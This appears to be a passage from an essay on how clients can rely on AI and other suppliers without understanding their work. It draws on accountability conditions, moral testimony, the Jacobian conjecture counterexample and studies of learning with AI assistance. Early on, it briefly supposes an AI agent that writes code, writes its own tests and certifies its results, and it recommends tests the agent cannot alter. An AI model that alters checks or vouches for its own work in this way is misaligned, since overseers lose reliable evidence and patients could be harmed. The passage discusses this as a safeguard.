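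He proposes that people who cannot fully understand a system should make their partial understanding *accountable*, and gives six necessary conditions. One of his examples is a software update, prepared with AI, for a device that delivers insulin automatically. Applied to that case, the conditions might look like this:

- **Bounded scope and explicit assumptions.** The engineers state which devices they tested and what they assumed about the glucose sensor.
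- **Inspectable evidence.** Other people can examine the changed code and the test results without relying on the AI's summary.
- **Assigned responsibility.** A particular person or role accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.
- **Visible residual unknowns.** The record says, for example, that nobody has tested what happens when the device loses its connection.
- **Actionability.** Clinicians know how to stop or reverse the update, and patients know how to challenge it.
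- **Maintenance over time.** Somebody reviews the approval when the sensor, the software or the AI model changes.

The conditions address honest ignorance as much as conflicting aims, and a supplier with aims of its own could undermine several of them. A list of unknowns gives little assurance if the supplier writes it and nobody can check it. Dykstra proposes separating the evidence from the agent whose work it supports. If an agent writes a change, writes the tests and certifies the results, it is only vouching for itself. A test suite that the agent cannot alter is better evidence. A second AI model with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives adds little, for the same reason that Goldman's guru gains no credibility from another disciple.

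Aghion and Tirole's model shows a weakness in assigning responsibility, which is that the person who signs for the update may have only formal authority. Dykstra accepts this, and says that a human approver provides accountability only with enough evidence, time and power to intervene. He also recommends deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, and narrowing its authority when there is less evidence. This only partly fits Dessein's result. Having little evidence is a reason to distrust a supplier, but a client who knows little also has the most to gain from delegating to one who is only slightly biased.

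Dykstra suggests two ways to test such arrangements. One is to pick an action and check whether each claim behind it can be traced to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. The other is to measure how long people take to notice that an earlier approval no longer holds. For example, a manufacturer could change the simulated sensor in a test version of the insulin device without telling anyone, then time how long it takes someone to withdraw the approval.

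## What does the client lose when the understanding stays outside?

A doctor who has read the approval record for an insulin device's new software may know that the update is safe. An engineer who worked on the update may also understand why. Either can decide to install it. But if a patient then starts taking a drug that disturbs the glucose sensor, the doctor has to ask whether the update is still safe, while the engineer may be able to work it out.

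Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) treats this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases, where slightly different reasons may lead to a different conclusion. The doctor can repeat the conclusion but has few of these abilities.

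Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding why is just more knowledge, such as knowledge of causes. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts this among the most debated issues in the field. The disagreement makes little difference to the doctor, because a verdict without an explanation gives her neither the abilities nor the extra knowledge.

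### Can one person give understanding to another?

Paulina Sliwa (2012) describes a man called Sam who sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks saving the child would be good, but it would ruin his expensive new suit, and he cannot decide. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. The advice covers only this case, so Sam might have to phone again if an adult were drowning next week, or if he were wearing an old suit.

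Kenneth Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* sets out the usual argument that something is wrong with acting on moral testimony. On this argument, an action has full moral worth only if the person understands why it is right. Testimony cannot provide that understanding, because people have to see for themselves how reasons support a conclusion. So actions based on testimony lack full moral worth. Adding reasons to the advice may not help, since Sam could memorise them without seeing why a life outweighs a suit.

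Boyd rejects the claim that testimony cannot provide understanding. Listeners always do some thinking of their own, if only to make sense of the words, and sometimes they do a great deal. He calls testimony *cooperative* when what listeners gain from it depends significantly on their own background. For example, Sam already knows that drowning kills and that suits are replaceable, so if his friend mentions both facts, he may see at once how they settle the question.

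One could object that the friend's words then only *cause* Sam to understand, as a bump on the head might, and that the understanding is his own work. For a client, the amount of background the listener has matters more. Sam has nearly all he needs, but a patient who hears a pharmacologist explain why two drugs interact may have almost none, and will leave knowing little more than that they do. So a supplier can pass on part of an understanding, and the most to clients who already understand a lot.

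### Is deferring worse when the question is moral?

Sliwa also discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, though they would not mind if she took her friend's word for how much protein is in a steak.

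In an earlier paper Hills argued that adults have strong reasons not to take anyone else's word on moral questions, even an expert's, though she allowed exceptions. David Enoch replies that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If Eleanor reasonably thinks her friend is more likely to be right, she would be reckless to ignore her friend's view. The essay *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but points out that they would not necessarily understand any better by disregarding it, since Eleanor can stop eating meat now and still think about the reasons later.

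Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks both sides have focused too much on how people form moral beliefs and too little on how they keep them. Suppose a friend tells you how far arctic foxes roam, and also that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. Twenty years later, it is fine if you still believe the first only because your friend said so, but disappointing if that is still your only reason for believing the second. He explains the difference by appealing to an ideal that adults make up their own minds on moral questions. This ideal creates a presumption against deferring, but urgency or a lack of time and ability can outweigh it.

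His point about keeping beliefs seems right, but the contrast may not be special to morality. It would also be disappointing if an engineer had designed bridges for twenty years and still knew only from a colleague that a certain joint was safe. She has to judge new joints, just as Eleanor has to judge leather, eggs and perhaps lab-grown meat. Much of the difference could arise because everyone faces new moral questions, while only engineers have to design bridges and few people need to apply a fact about foxes to new cases.

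### What an idea needs around it

Benson-Tilsen gives two more general reasons why a verdict is worth less than the understanding behind it. The first is that an idea gets its meaning from its links to other ideas and abilities, as his example of the simulated coffee cup showed. Some ideas draw on a whole mind. "Try an easier related question" is useful advice only to someone who can think of related questions, answer them and see which parts of the answers apply to the original. If Alice sees Bob taking short steps with his eyes shut and his arms held out, she can understand why by imagining how she would walk in his place. If she knew only the rule that people with closed eyes take short steps, she could not predict what Bob would do at a staircase.

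His second reason is that only a mind can extend an idea to new situations, which is why stored answers go out of date. A client who has only the answer must go back to the supplier for each new situation, and may not notice that the situation is new.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 mathematicians received a result that was easy to confirm but very hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two *nearby* inputs to the same output, it never sends *any* two inputs to the same output.

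On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a map with three inputs that breaks this rule. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Proof assistants confirmed the counterexample the same day.

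A reader can check part of it with school algebra. The map's third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. It is also 0 at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4). The other two outputs match as well, so the map sends three different inputs to the same point. To confirm that nearby inputs never land on the same point, one calculates the map's *Jacobian*, which measures how the map stretches space around each point. The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, and any nonzero constant would have been enough.

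The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the check is extremely quick but the map looks like "a massive miracle". All 1,329 possible nonconstant terms in the Jacobian of such a map have to vanish, while a polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

The explanation on his blog, *What's new*, starts with something familiar, which is multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, three different pairs have the product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3):

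- (x − 1) and (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) and (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) and (x² − 3x + 2)

So a map that takes each pair to its product sends three inputs to one output, but these inputs are not close together. If the two polynomials in a pair share no root, then after a small change to the pair one can still tell which root of the product came from the linear one. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, as long as an extra equation rules out trivial changes such as doubling one polynomial and halving the other.

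This is nearly a counterexample, but the pairs form a curved four-dimensional set and the conjecture is about flat space. Tao considers only the cubics that meet one further condition, which leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs. There are essentially three kinds of condition. With exactly one of them, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the set into ordinary three-dimensional space and the multiplication map into Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

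The digestion explained what had looked like a coincidence, though it did not make the result any more certain. Three inputs share an output because a cubic has three roots. Someone who has only the formula cannot tell which of its numbers matter. Following the explanation would let them try products of other degrees or ask why the other two conditions fail, which is the ability to handle similar cases that Hills describes.

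Other people had already explained the map in geometric terms, but Tao rewrote the explanation as an exercise for himself. He did the last step with methods from analysis, the field he knows best, rather than those an algebraic geometer would have used. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, he was linking the result to what he already understood. He also discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm some calculations, so clients can build their own understanding with outside help.

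Even Tao has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why one condition works, though he can show by calculation that it does. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took another approach and got less far. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them.

### Do people notice what they are missing?

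Tao knew that he did not yet understand the map. People are often less aware of such gaps with familiar things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of some of these devices, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but they found the drop in other groups too. The drop was smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know a name.

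Other people's understanding can add to the illusion. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told participants about invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists could not yet explain it. Nobody saw an explanation, but participants who were told that scientists had one rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when the explanation was described as secret, so participants seem to have counted understanding they thought they could get as their own. This is partly reasonable, because a client who can ask an expert is better off than one who can't, but a client who already feels knowledgeable may not ask.

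Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more moderate about a political policy after trying to explain how it would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close replications in 2021. As in the original study, participants rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their opinions did not become more moderate. So people may discover that they do not understand something and go on acting as before.

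### What people learn when AI helps them

Clients who get help with a task may also miss the chance to learn from it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, and students with a version designed to give hints instead of answers did 127% better. When everyone then took an exam without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

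Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a random half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

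The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

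The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that people had used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
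| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group also had the assistant write their code, but took a few minutes longer than the first group and learned far more. Two people are too few to prove much, though, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern fits Bastani's result that the design of the help matters.

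The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that write code without waiting for questions. Participants who used AI reported learning less, so they were at least partly aware of what they had missed.

Neither trial tested whether people lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed.

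*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) examines data in which students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may not be due to AI.

AI systems that learn from experience could have the same problem. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent should use an outside tool only for tasks it cannot reliably do by reasoning alone. An agent that keeps delegating tasks it could do itself will get correct answers but will not improve at those tasks. They offer this as a proposition, not an experimental result. The rule seems too strict for a client that will always have the tool and does not need to improve.

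### Cognitive debt

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term *cognitive debt* for what people accumulate when AI speeds up development so much that they no longer have a good mental model of what their software does and how it works. The term is modelled on technical debt, the future work that programmers create for themselves by writing hasty code.

Willison quotes Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher who coached a team of students. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but the bigger problem Storey found was that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Willison had a similar experience when he had AI add whole features to some projects and didn't review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but each new feature became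 harder to think about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

These are anecdotes, and student teams got lost in their own code long before AI could write it for them. But the anecdotes do suggest that missing understanding causes trouble for people who have to change the code. Millions of people call `sorted()` without knowing how it works and lose nothing, because they never have to change it and its specification contains all they need to know. Storey's students had to change their program, so they needed the understanding that Python's users can leave to its developers. Willison similarly sees little reason to study code that just fetches data and puts it in a standard format, but he wants to understand the core of an application.

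Some programmers try to reduce the debt with more help from AI. Willison reports that one person asks for two versions of every plan, a technical one for the model to follow and an entertaining essay for the person to read. If Boyd is right, this can work for readers who know enough to do their share.

### Is there a fixed amount of thinking to do?

Masley argues in *The lump of cognition fallacy* that much of the worry about outsourcing thought mistakenly assumes there is a fixed amount of thinking to do. Economists reject the similar idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a newcomer takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. Masley points out that thinking usually leads to more things to think about. People who watch a film let hundreds of others invent the story, music and sets, and come away with more to think about than if they had imagined a film of their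 own. Following other people's recipes has let him cook more ambitious meals.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a chatbot's thoughts simply replace the user's. But Masley agrees that people should not outsource thinking that builds knowledge they will need later, such as homework, or hand over vital problems to a source they do not fully trust. *Outsourcing thinking*, a response to his essay, accepts his main point and his exceptions but argues that the latter cover much more of life than he thinks. Its author learned as a piano student that jazz players improvise well because they have played many existing tunes over and over. In the same way, a researcher who gave all of a project's dull administration to a chatbot would have more time for research but a poorer basis for deciding the project's direction.

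The trials support Masley less than one might expect. In Shen and Tamkin's main study, the assistant freed little time for other thought, and the programmers who used it learned less about Trio, the Python library they were working with. But the study covered only one session. If those programmers never need Trio again, they have lost nothing that matters, and over a year an assistant might leave them time to learn something more useful. To judge what people lose, it is better to ask whether they will later need what the work would have taught them than how much thinking they do.

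### Which understanding to keep

A client needs enough understanding to ask the right question. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. When non-mathematicians consult mathematicians, they probably don't ask the question whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics often takes close collaboration. Cohn's claim seems too strong for routine requests, since people who want a sorted list know to ask for one. It is more convincing for new problems, where finding the right question is often a large part of the work.

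Clients must also be able to interpret the answer. The new counterexample shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false for maps with three or more inputs, but the two-input case is still open. An engineer who works with two inputs and sees the headline "Jacobian conjecture false" could easily conclude that it is false for her case too. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know what the conjecture states and which cases the result covers, but she does not need Tao's explanation.

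The ability to notice failure may be the hardest to keep. Shen and Tamkin's two groups differed most in their skill at finding errors, which people need when they supervise work they no longer do themselves. Wentworth's ignorant clients could not correct mistakes because they could not spot them. How much a client has to know depends on how visible the failures are. Anyone can see that a list is out of order, but a patient may need to know which symptoms his drug should relieve, how soon, and which side effects mean he should stop taking it.

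People overrate their understanding, so clients cannot safely rely on feeling that they know enough. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered that they had overrated theirs by writing an explanation, and a client can do the same on a smaller scale. Before he leaves the surgery, the patient can try to tell the doctor what the drug is for and what would show that it is not working, and ask about anything he cannot explain.
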